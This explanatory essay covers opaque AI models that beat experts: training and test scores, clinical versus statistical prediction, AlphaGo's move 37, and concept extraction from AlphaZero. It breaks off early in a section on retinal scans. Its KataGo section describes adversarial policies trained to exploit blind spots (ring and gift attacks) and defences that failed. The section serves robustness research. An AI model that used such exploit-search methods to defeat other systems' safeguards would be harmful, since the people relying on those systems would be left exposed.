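# AI Systems That Outperform Experts Without Explaining How, and How Their Performance Can Be Checked

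## How a model can beat experts without anyone knowing how

Some artificial intelligence systems outperform human specialists at a task, yet nobody, including the people who built them, can say in usable terms why they give a particular answer. Researchers call such a system an opaque model, or a black box. The name is slightly misleading, since anyone with access to the model can see its inputs, its outputs and every number in between. But people cannot turn those numbers into reasons.

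The best-known cases come from board games and from medicine, where models read scans, estimate a patient's risk of dying and propose diagnoses. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reports that regulators have approved medical AI systems at a rapidly rising rate over the past five to ten years, although their use in clinics is still at an early stage. A doctor who cannot see a model's reasons needs another basis for believing it, usually a test score. Whether the score is a good enough basis depends on how the model achieved it.

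### Training and testing a network

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are long calculations done in layers. For a chest X-ray, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights), adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for "cancer", say between 0 and 1. An image network can have millions of weights, and nobody picks their values by hand.

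Training sets them. Engineers collect a large number of examples and attach to each a label, the answer that the model should give: "cancer" or "no cancer". The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the score with the label and computes a number for the error. Then it works out, for every weight, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight went up a little, and it moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the error:

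new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

A toy network has a single weight, 0.3, which it multiplies by its input. For an input of 2 it outputs 0.6, but the correct label is 1. The squared error is 0.16, and its slope with respect to the weight is −1.6. With a step size of 0.05, training raises the weight by 0.08 to 0.38, which raises the output to 0.76 and reduces the error to below 0.06. Training a real network makes the same kind of correction to millions of weights at once, for one small batch of examples after another, usually over many passes through the data.

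A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, which would not help with new patients. Engineers therefore hold some cases out of training and score the finished model on them.

### Reading the scores

Suppose a model scores nine people. Four are sick, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five are healthy, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the hospital flags everyone above 0.5, it catches three of the four sick people, a sensitivity of 75%, and correctly clears four of the five healthy people, a specificity of 80%. If it lowers the threshold to 0.25, sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 60%. Because moving the threshold can raise either figure while lowering the other, one figure alone is of little use for judging the model.

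The AUC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. This example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one sick and one healthy person, and the sick person scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 17/20 = 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

None of the three figures depends on how common the disease is, so they can make a model look better than it is. In a group of 10,000 people of whom 100 are sick, the first threshold produces 75 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones.

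All three also need a reference standard to score against. This is whatever the testers treat as the truth, such as a biopsy result, a later death or the vote of a panel of doctors.

### Where the advantage comes from

The first way a model can beat experts is by learning from labels that don't depend on their opinions. A model trained on doctors' opinions mostly reproduces them. It may smooth out the slips of individual doctors, and so beat most of them one at a time, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share. A model trained on biopsy results, or on what later happened to the patient, doesn't have this limit, because it can pick up signs that no doctor has noticed. Such labels are often hard to get. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of lung nodules. Biopsy is the accepted standard, but many patients with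 a nodule never have one, so developers fall back on experienced doctors to mark up the scans, and those doctors differ in their judgement and standards. The recorded outcome can also be a poor measure of what the model is meant to predict. Zhang and Zhang cite an algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Health systems spend less on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them healthier than they were.

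Models can also learn from a very large number of cases. A radiologist who reads 50 images a day, 220 days a year, for 35 years will read 385,000 images, but will never learn what happened to many of the patients. A training set can contain that many images, each with an answer attached, and the model can go through them repeatedly.

Consistency also helps. An ordinary image classifier gives the same scan the same score every time, while a doctor's judgment can differ between a Monday morning and the end of a night shift. But the classifier is just as consistent when it is wrong. Zhang and Zhang note that a flaw in an automated system may endanger more patients than one doctor's misdiagnosis, because the system repeats the error across patients.

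The fourth advantage, the adding up of weak cues, is the least intuitive and matters most for the question of opacity. Suppose 25 signs each bear faintly on whether a patient has a disease. Each one, on its own, points the right way for 60% of patients, which is barely worth a doctor's attention. Now let them vote and go with the majority. If the cues are independent, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

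C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k)

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to pick k cues out of 25. The majority is right whenever k is 13 or more, and adding up those terms gives 0.846. So 25 signs that are each right 60% of the time make a verdict that is right about 85% of the time. On average 15 of the 25 are right, with a typical swing of about 2.4 either way, and the vote fails only when the number drops to 12 or lower. Five such cues would give 68%. A hundred and one would give about 98%.

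That calculation assumes the signs err independently. If all 25 go wrong on the same patients, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single sign. Real cues overlap, so real gains are smaller. But weighting the cues can improve on a plain vote when some are more accurate than others. For independent cues and two equally likely answers, the best weight for a cue that is right with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a sign that is right 80% of the time should count about 3.4 times as much as one that is right 60% of the time. No clinician can keep 25 such weights in their head, but training a network amounts to a search for weights of this general kind, on a far larger scale and with cues that interact.

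No single sign decided the case, so none can be given as the reason. About fifteen weak signs pointed one way and ten pointed the other. These 25 signs have names, so someone could at least list them.

### Formulas against clinicians, from 1928

None of this requires a neural network, or even a computer. The oldest known comparison of a formula with expert judgement in forecasting behaviour dates from 1928, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). Using the records of 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as type of crime, age and earlier offences, pointed to success or failure for each man. Each factor was a weak cue, and all had equal weight. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts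 with the same facts available.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed the results in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, an online collection of extracts, reproduces his figures. Two psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of their predictions of success, compared with 76% for the tally, and in 30% and 51% of their predictions of failure, compared with 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists could also set aside cases they found doubtful, while the tally had to give a prediction for every man.

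Meehl's book collected 16 to 20 studies of this sort, depending on which ones are considered relevant. In all but one, the statistical prediction was about as good as the clinician's or better. Grove and Meehl report that the exception's statistics were inflated and that it should have counted as a tie.

Often the clinicians had far more information than the model. Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 first-year students at Minnesota compared an equation that used only school rank and an aptitude score with counsellors who had both numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The equation's forecasts of the students' grades correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, while the counsellors' forecasts correlated at 0.35 and 0.69. Meehl called the difference insignificant in 1954, but he and Grove later called the men's gap significant. With only 73 men,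 the earlier reading looks safer. Even a tie would mean that the counsellors predicted no better than the equation despite their extra information.

In another study described in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, skilled judges read interviews and rated each case on several factors. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted how the cases would develop, with a correlation of 0.52 on 47 new cases. When three of the same judges made an overall prediction from the same interviews, their forecasts had no validity and did not agree with one another. The judges observed well enough but could not combine their observations into a valid prediction.

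Meehl thought it was too early for a sweeping generalisation. He knew little about how skilled the clinicians in his studies were. In some studies, the researchers tested the equation on the same people they had used to fit it, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a psychosis.

Forty years of further studies mostly removed that reservation. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled comparisons from across human health and behaviour. "Mechanical" meant any fixed procedure that gives the same output for the same data. As Grove and Meehl describe the design, the team searched for English-language studies since the 1920s and found 136, with 617 comparisons. They included a study only if both methods judged the same people and one method's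 information was the same as, or part of, the other's. In practice the clinician usually had more information than the formula, and never had less. They called a study decisive if the gap between the methods was at least as large as that between a 50% and a 60% hit rate, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

By that measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinician. The eight had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common, so they do not show where clinicians could be expected to predict better. Experience and years of training made little or no difference. Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

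That is a modest edge, and in about half the studies there was hardly any, but the methods were often just a short sum. The result also shows that a method can outperform experts without being opaque, because anyone could read Burgess's tally, check it, and argue about whether a given factor belonged there. In the older studies, people usually gathered the facts and the formula only combined them. A neural network that starts from pixels does both, using cues that it forms itself and that have no names.

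### What exactly nobody understands

People complain that models are opaque for several largely unrelated reasons. A company may keep its model a trade secret. A patient or a judge may lack the training to follow the technical material. Zhang and Zhang expect better regulation and education to ease both problems. Neither would help the engineers, who have full access and extensive training but still cannot follow the path from input to output because it is too complex. This section discusses only this last kind of opacity.

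Engineers can know a great deal about a model without knowing how it reaches its answers. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a paper on AI in mathematics, stresses that the training procedure is entirely transparent, and that students in a first machine-learning class often have to program its central correction step themselves. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network consists of millions of weights. Engineers can print every weight and repeat every multiplication, and in that sense they have a complete description of the network. They still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

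Lillicrap and Kording think these systems are hard to explain because they are hard to compress. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. Networks that classify everyday photographs are hard to shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and people can't make sense of even the shrunken versions. Lillicrap and Kording's explanation is that the world is full of facts that don't follow from any general principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to be holding them. A network that has learned thousands of such facts can't be summarized briefly because the facts themselves can't be.

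Other researchers are less resigned. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that it seems reasonable to expect some description shorter than a full list of weights and activity values, but grants that a satisfying one may not exist for every network. Both sides could be right, since a description a hundred times shorter than the weights would be a scientific achievement but could still be far too long for a doctor to use while seeing a patient. In 2026, Hatherley and colleagues still write that not even the designers of deep networks can scrutinise the reasoning behind each output.

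Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity makes "nobody knows how it works" more exact. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters. They know the training procedure, but they cannot trace which past patients made the network classify a certain kind of shadow as suspicious. The parameters are sensitive to tiny changes in the data, and even to the order of the examples. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. The main cause is size, since nobody can keep millions of weights in mind at once.

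We can know where a model's parameters came from and still not understand why it made a particular decision. A simple spam filter, for example, might store how often each of a million words and phrases appeared in past spam. Anyone can check any of those figures by recounting the old messages. But when the filter blocks a long message because of the combined effect of thousands of small figures, no reader can take in why. A large neural network is opaque in both ways, and for a doctor looking at a scan, the inability to understand the model's decision is the more serious problem.

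Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements, yet people still rely on those experts. Other specialists are wary of relying on machines in the same way. They would keep black-box models out of high-stakes decisions and use models that people can understand instead.

### How a good score can mislead

Training makes a model rely on any cue that reduces its errors, wherever the cue comes from. If dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside moles that worry them, for example, rulers will appear more often in photographs of cancerous moles. This is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the collected data for some reason other than the disease. A model that relies on the ruler instead of the mole is using a shortcut.

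Many spurious correlations come from a confounder, a factor that influences both the feature and the outcome. For instance, age contributes to both grey hair and heart disease, so grey hair predicts heart disease without causing it. Such a feature can predict well while the correlation holds. It fails when conditions change, or when someone treats it as a cause and tries to prevent heart disease by dyeing grey hair.

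The held-out test cannot detect this shortcut if its photographs come from the same clinics as the training photographs, because they contain the same rulers and the shortcut still works. Researchers call this kind of test internal validation. It can expose a model that has memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a cue that works only in those clinics.

External validation uses data from a different source, such as another hospital or another country. It is a harder test because of distribution shift, the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Zhang and Zhang mention a melanoma system that is hard to use on darker skin because its image collection contained so few examples, and models that learned from leading hospitals' data and then made errors in community clinics. A critic could have read the 21 factors in Burgess's tally and removed an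 absurd one before anybody used it. A network has no such list, so people usually discover that it relies on rulers only when it is run on photographs without them.

Even then, a drop in the score could be due to a lost shortcut, a different scanner or a different mix of patients. A model that still relies on a shortcut could also keep its score, because the second clinic may use rulers too. If researchers pool scans from two hospitals, one with far more sick patients than the other, a model can score well just by recognising the hospital.

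## AlphaGo's move 37 and the undetected weakness of Go programs

Go avoids most of the problems that make medical scores hard to trust. The rules determine who has won, so the reference standard is not in dispute, and a program can produce unlimited new examples by playing more games. Go also produced the most famous case of a winning move that experts could not explain, which could be used to argue for trusting opaque models elsewhere.

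In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) counts more than 94 quadrillion different openings of seven moves. No program can examine them all, and until 2015 the best programs played the full-sized game only at the level of good amateurs.

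### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, combined two neural networks with a search.

The policy network took a board position and gave every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions, taken from 160,000 games that strong amateurs had played on an internet server. DeepMind then had the program play against copies of itself and adjusted the network towards moves that led to wins.

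The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position, regardless of the margin. AlphaGo would therefore choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20 points.

The search used both networks to look ahead. Each simulation followed a path of moves and replies from the current position to a position that the search had not yet examined. The program estimated the chance of winning there as just described, but also mixed in the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game. It then updated the average estimate for every move on the path. After many simulations, it played the move that the search had visited most often.

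At each step along the path, the search picked the move with the highest total under a rule that programmers call PUCT:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimated chance of winning across all simulations that included this move, so the first term favours moves that have done well so far. P is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant that programmers set. The second term is therefore a bonus for moves with a high policy network probability and few visits so far. This bonus shrinks as n grows, so the choice then depends mainly on Q.

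Suppose the search has visited a position 400 times, so that √N is 20, and let c be 1. The obvious move has a probability of 0.4, 300 visits and an average of 0.50. Its bonus is 0.4 × 20/301, or about 0.03, for a total of 0.53. An odd-looking move has a probability of only 0.01, but its three visits have averaged 0.56. Its bonus is 0.01 × 20/4 = 0.05, for a total of 0.61, so the next simulation goes to the odd move. If its average falls to 0.45 over the next 20 visits, its total drops to about 0.46 and the search returns to the obvious move. If the average holds at 0.56, the search keeps visiting the odd move, and the program can end up playing it.

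That is how a program that started by imitating people could choose a move that people would almost never make. The same rule can also make the search miss the best move on the board. An untried move with a probability of 0.0001 would have a bonus of just 0.002 in this position, so the search could easily leave it untried.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo won the first game and played Black in the second, on 10 March. Move 37 of that game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side away from the edge, to keep it from expanding toward the center. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, which put AlphaGo's on the fifth. Go teachers generally advise against a shoulder hit that high because it lets the opponent take a large territory along the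 side.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank commentating in English, called the move creative and unique, and most professionals would not have considered it. Lee took unusually long to reply. He resigned after 211 moves and said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

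AlphaGo won the game, but not necessarily because of move 37. An Younggil, another professional, called the move "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" but praised Lee's answer as exquisite, and thought control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. Each side played more than a hundred moves, so the final result is weak evidence about any one of them. A fairer test would be to play on from the same position many times, with and without move 37, and count the wins.

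For each candidate move, AlphaGo's search records the policy network's probability, the number of visits, the average estimated chance of winning and the predicted line of play. DeepMind's engineers could therefore see how far the search had come to rate the shoulder hit above the usual moves, and which replies it had examined.

A Go player who asks why AlphaGo chose a move wants a different kind of answer, perhaps that the stone weakens one white group while helping Black's stones in the centre. The search doesn't produce reasons like that. The lines of play come closest, because a player can follow them and see what happens if White resists, which is more than a network that classifies scans can offer. But every line stops at a position where the program has only a number from the value network, with no explanation of how the network reached it. One of AlphaGo's creators admitted that the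 team had programmed the machine to play but had no idea what moves it would come up with.

Some of AlphaGo's strange moves can be explained in general terms by its objective, which was to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin. Commentators thought move 167 in the same game was a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance to fight back. But a move that looked slack could mean that AlphaGo was far enough ahead to give up points for safety. Knowing what a model was trained to maximise can explain a whole class of its choices in this way, but it does not explain why AlphaGo played on that particular point at move 37.

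### Move 78

Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo built a strong position in the centre, and commentators had begun to think Lee could not win. With his 78th move, Lee wedged a white stone between black ones in the middle of the board. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, called it a divine move and said he had not foreseen it.

AlphaGo's reply was poor, but its estimated chance of winning at that moment was about 70%. The estimate dropped sharply only at move 87, and the program then played a series of very bad moves up to move 101. Lee was ahead by move 92. AlphaGo resigned after move 180, when its estimate had fallen below 20%, the threshold DeepMind had set for resigning.

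David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected a known weakness of this kind of search. The search saves time by barely exploring moves that look unpromising, and occasionally one of them is decisive. His explanation is plausible because the selection rule gives almost no bonus to a move with a tiny probability. But it is an informed guess, since he wrote before anyone had published an analysis of what the program had computed.

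AlphaGo went against human judgement at move 37 and won that game, but it lost another in which its estimate at move 79 was equally definite. Observers at the time could not tell from the estimate whether the program was right, because the estimate came from the same networks and search whose reliability was in doubt.

AlphaGo had a smaller failure of the same sort in the fifth game. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said that it had made a bad mistake early on, and Redmond speculated that it had missed a sequence called the tombstone squeeze. Go players learn to recognise this pattern, which is hard to work out from scratch because it takes many moves. AlphaGo recovered and won.

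### Getting the reasons out

In 2017 AlphaGo Master, a later version of DeepMind's AlphaGo, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. Ke said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. If these programs had found ideas that no human knew, people might be able to extract them.

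The most direct attempt used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, so that a weighted sum of them measures how strongly the concept is present.

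To find such a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had considered and rejected. If v stands for the weights, z⁺ for the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ for its activity along a rejected one, they looked for the v with the smallest total size (the sum of its entries with minus signs dropped) that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the line. Keeping the total size small pushes most of the weights to zero, which leaves a simpler concept. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

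This produces far too many candidates, most of them already familiar or useful in only one position. The team therefore took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a candidate's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the candidates that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

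Finally, the researchers tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each one solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12 and another from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

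Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, which seems right, since only four grandmasters took part and no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions. The grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, although players at that level already do this routinely.

In one puzzle from the study, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This sacrifice favours White because Black's pawn has advanced; otherwise White would be lost. That explanation makes sense in chess terms, but people wrote it by following the program's line and comparing it with the alternative. The method itself produces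 a direction and a set of example positions. When Schut and colleagues tried to describe what the examples of this concept had in common, they conceded that the link was perhaps not immediately clear.

Most Go professionals have learned from programs in a less formal way. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a strong open-source program, to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move the program rated best. The quality of human moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

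Players also began to leave known sequences earlier, and their new moves became better. Before the programs arrived, new moves scored about 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved.

Memorising the program's moves would produce some of this improvement. Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched the program's first choice, about 40% of them, and found a similar rise in quality in the rest. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a sequence not found in any recorded game, and in replies to an opponent's unexpected moves. So the players seem to have learned something more general than a list of answers. However, the study used KataGo to rate the moves, so players who learned to prefer the kinds of moves such programs play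 would score better even where those moves were mistakes.

Timing alone cannot show that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that provide better evidence. In one, the quality of moves was stable until a free engine came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. In the other, Korean players serving in the army without access to such an engine did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Both groups could know about DeepMind's match, but the soldiers had no program that would let them try an alternative to any move and immediately see how the estimate changed.

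Other measures show a smaller or earlier change. Beheim studied the first two moves of 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found that AI changed them only modestly and briefly, though there is little room for new ideas that early in a game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fates of separate groups on the board depend on one another. Professionals now sustain more of this interdependence than they used to, but the rise began after 2008, when weaker programs with tree search already existed, and peaked between 2016 and 2019.

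Thousands of professionals studied these Go programs closely for years but apparently did not notice that the programs failed to detect a certain kind of danger.

### The attack on KataGo

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learns by playing against itself and combines policy and value estimates with a tree search. By 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to download, and amateurs and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games.

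Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Like any player, this adversary could only place stones or pass. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary's network started out random and played game after game against frozen copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

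The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It claimed a small corner and left a few stones scattered in KataGo's area. KataGo passed, as a human would in an obviously won position, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on, KataGo's area did not count because the stray stones were still there. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

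They repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join into a large ring, which the adversary then surrounds. A surrounded group generally needs two separate empty points inside it to be safe, since the opponent cannot fill both at once. KataGo's ring lacks these, yet the program plays elsewhere while the adversary fills the empty points next to the ring one by one. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, when nothing can save the ring.

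More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still wins most games. Researchers measure search in visits, the number of simulations per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 58% to 84%, but even 58% is high against such a strong player.

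The adversary beats KataGo because it found a type of position that KataGo misjudges. It is not good at Go, and it loses to human amateurs whom KataGo beats. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, so greater computing power does not explain its wins either.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack. Playing on a public server without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players used ring attacks to beat the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The adversary, trained only on KataGo, did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against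 ELF OpenGo.

Researchers still only partly understand why KataGo misjudges rings. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with the ring closed and one with it broken, and found the clearest differences in a few channels of layer 26. This shows where in the network something related to the error occurs, but not why the error occurs. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Its developer hypothesized that the program may have learned a local way of checking whether a group is alive that fails on large rings.

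### Defences that did not hold

KataGo's developer first tried to fix the weakness through training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against KataGo's improved versions, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

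Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own approach, which by then had been in use for more than twice as long. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they tested the developer's hypothesis by building a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

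The table gives the win rates of the best-suited attacks from both papers.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | none | 100% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of May 2023, practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
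| KataGo of May 2023, practice on rings | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo of December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, more practice still | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the attackers had different amounts of training, but the defences made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the arms-race version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Each round of the arms race also produced a KataGo that reliably beat every earlier adversary once it had a little search. But KataGo had to learn the variants almost one at a time, because what it learned from one did not carry over well to the next. To a human player, the rings in these attacks differ only in trivial ways, such as the size of the small group inside,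 and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them.

The vision transformer result counts against the developer's hypothesis. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might still do better. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, which never exploit the mistake.

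They also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and the rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents KataGo from taking a stone back. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, well above the number KataGo needs to outplay humans. KataGo has this weakness even though its input marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids.

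These 2024 results appear to be the most recent published test of such defences. Researchers still use KataGo, and Cerioli and colleagues used it in 2026 to evaluate decades of professional games. That is reasonable because giant rings hardly ever decide ordinary games, but KataGo would be a poor choice for evaluating a game in which one player was building such a ring.

### From Go to medicine

The argument by analogy is roughly that move 37 deserved trust without an explanation because AlphaGo won, even though professionals would not have played the move and could not say why it was good. By the same reasoning, a medical model deserves trust if its diagnoses keep turning out to be right, even if doctors cannot explain them.

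This argument is partly right. An expert's failure to see a reason is not evidence that there is none, and the improvement in professional play after 2016 shows that a whole profession can share correctable errors for decades. Medicine might also have things to learn from its own unexplained models. But AlphaGo earned trust as a program, through its record, and winning a single game is weak evidence that any one move in it was good.

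That record was also unusually easy to collect. The rules of Go are fixed, so a program faces the same game wherever and whenever it plays, while a hospital can change its scanners or start seeing different patients. Every finished game has a certain result, whereas many lung nodules are never biopsied. Anyone with a strong program can replay a position a thousand times with a different move each time. Medicine can't rerun a patient's treatment this way, so it has to compare groups of patients in randomised trials. Errors in Go also do little harm. AlphaGo's mistake in game four lost DeepMind the game and earned Lee a $20,000 bonus. Schut and colleagues give a similar reason for working on chess, where it is easier to check whether a new idea is useful than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

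KataGo had all these advantages too. It had played an enormous number of training games whose results were certain, and people all over the world had used it and studied its moves for three years. Wang and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

Testing on more games of the same sort would not have helped much. If a program plays 1,000 games without a certain failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of such games, because a failure that frequent would go unseen in 1,000 games only about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). This bound holds only for the kind of games the tester sampled. Against an opponent who steers every game towards the failure, the rate can be 97%. Self-play is an extreme form of internal validation, because the program under test generates its own test cases. The weakness was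 found when someone trained a program to search for ways to make KataGo lose.

Patients do not try to defeat a hospital's model, so the 97% is no guide to how often a medical model would fail. KataGo also remains an excellent teacher for ordinary players. But distribution shift can expose a medical model to unfamiliar cases without anyone attacking it, and Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go, where the rules limit what can happen. A doctor also cannot count on the model's own confidence to flag the dangerous cases, since KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed above 99% until its ring was one move from capture.

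## Scans from which models read a patient's sex or race

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a neural network can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina very accurately. Researchers can check its answers against the patient's record, with a certainty that is rare in medical tasks. Because the record already contains the answer, the task has no clinical use, and eye doctors never learned to do it. Researchers have been trying to explain the result since the paper appeared in a journal in 2018.

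### What the network could predict

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye through the pupil. The optic disc is the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the main blood vessels fan out from it. The macula, the area for sharp central vision, lies to one side of the disc and has the fovea at its centre.

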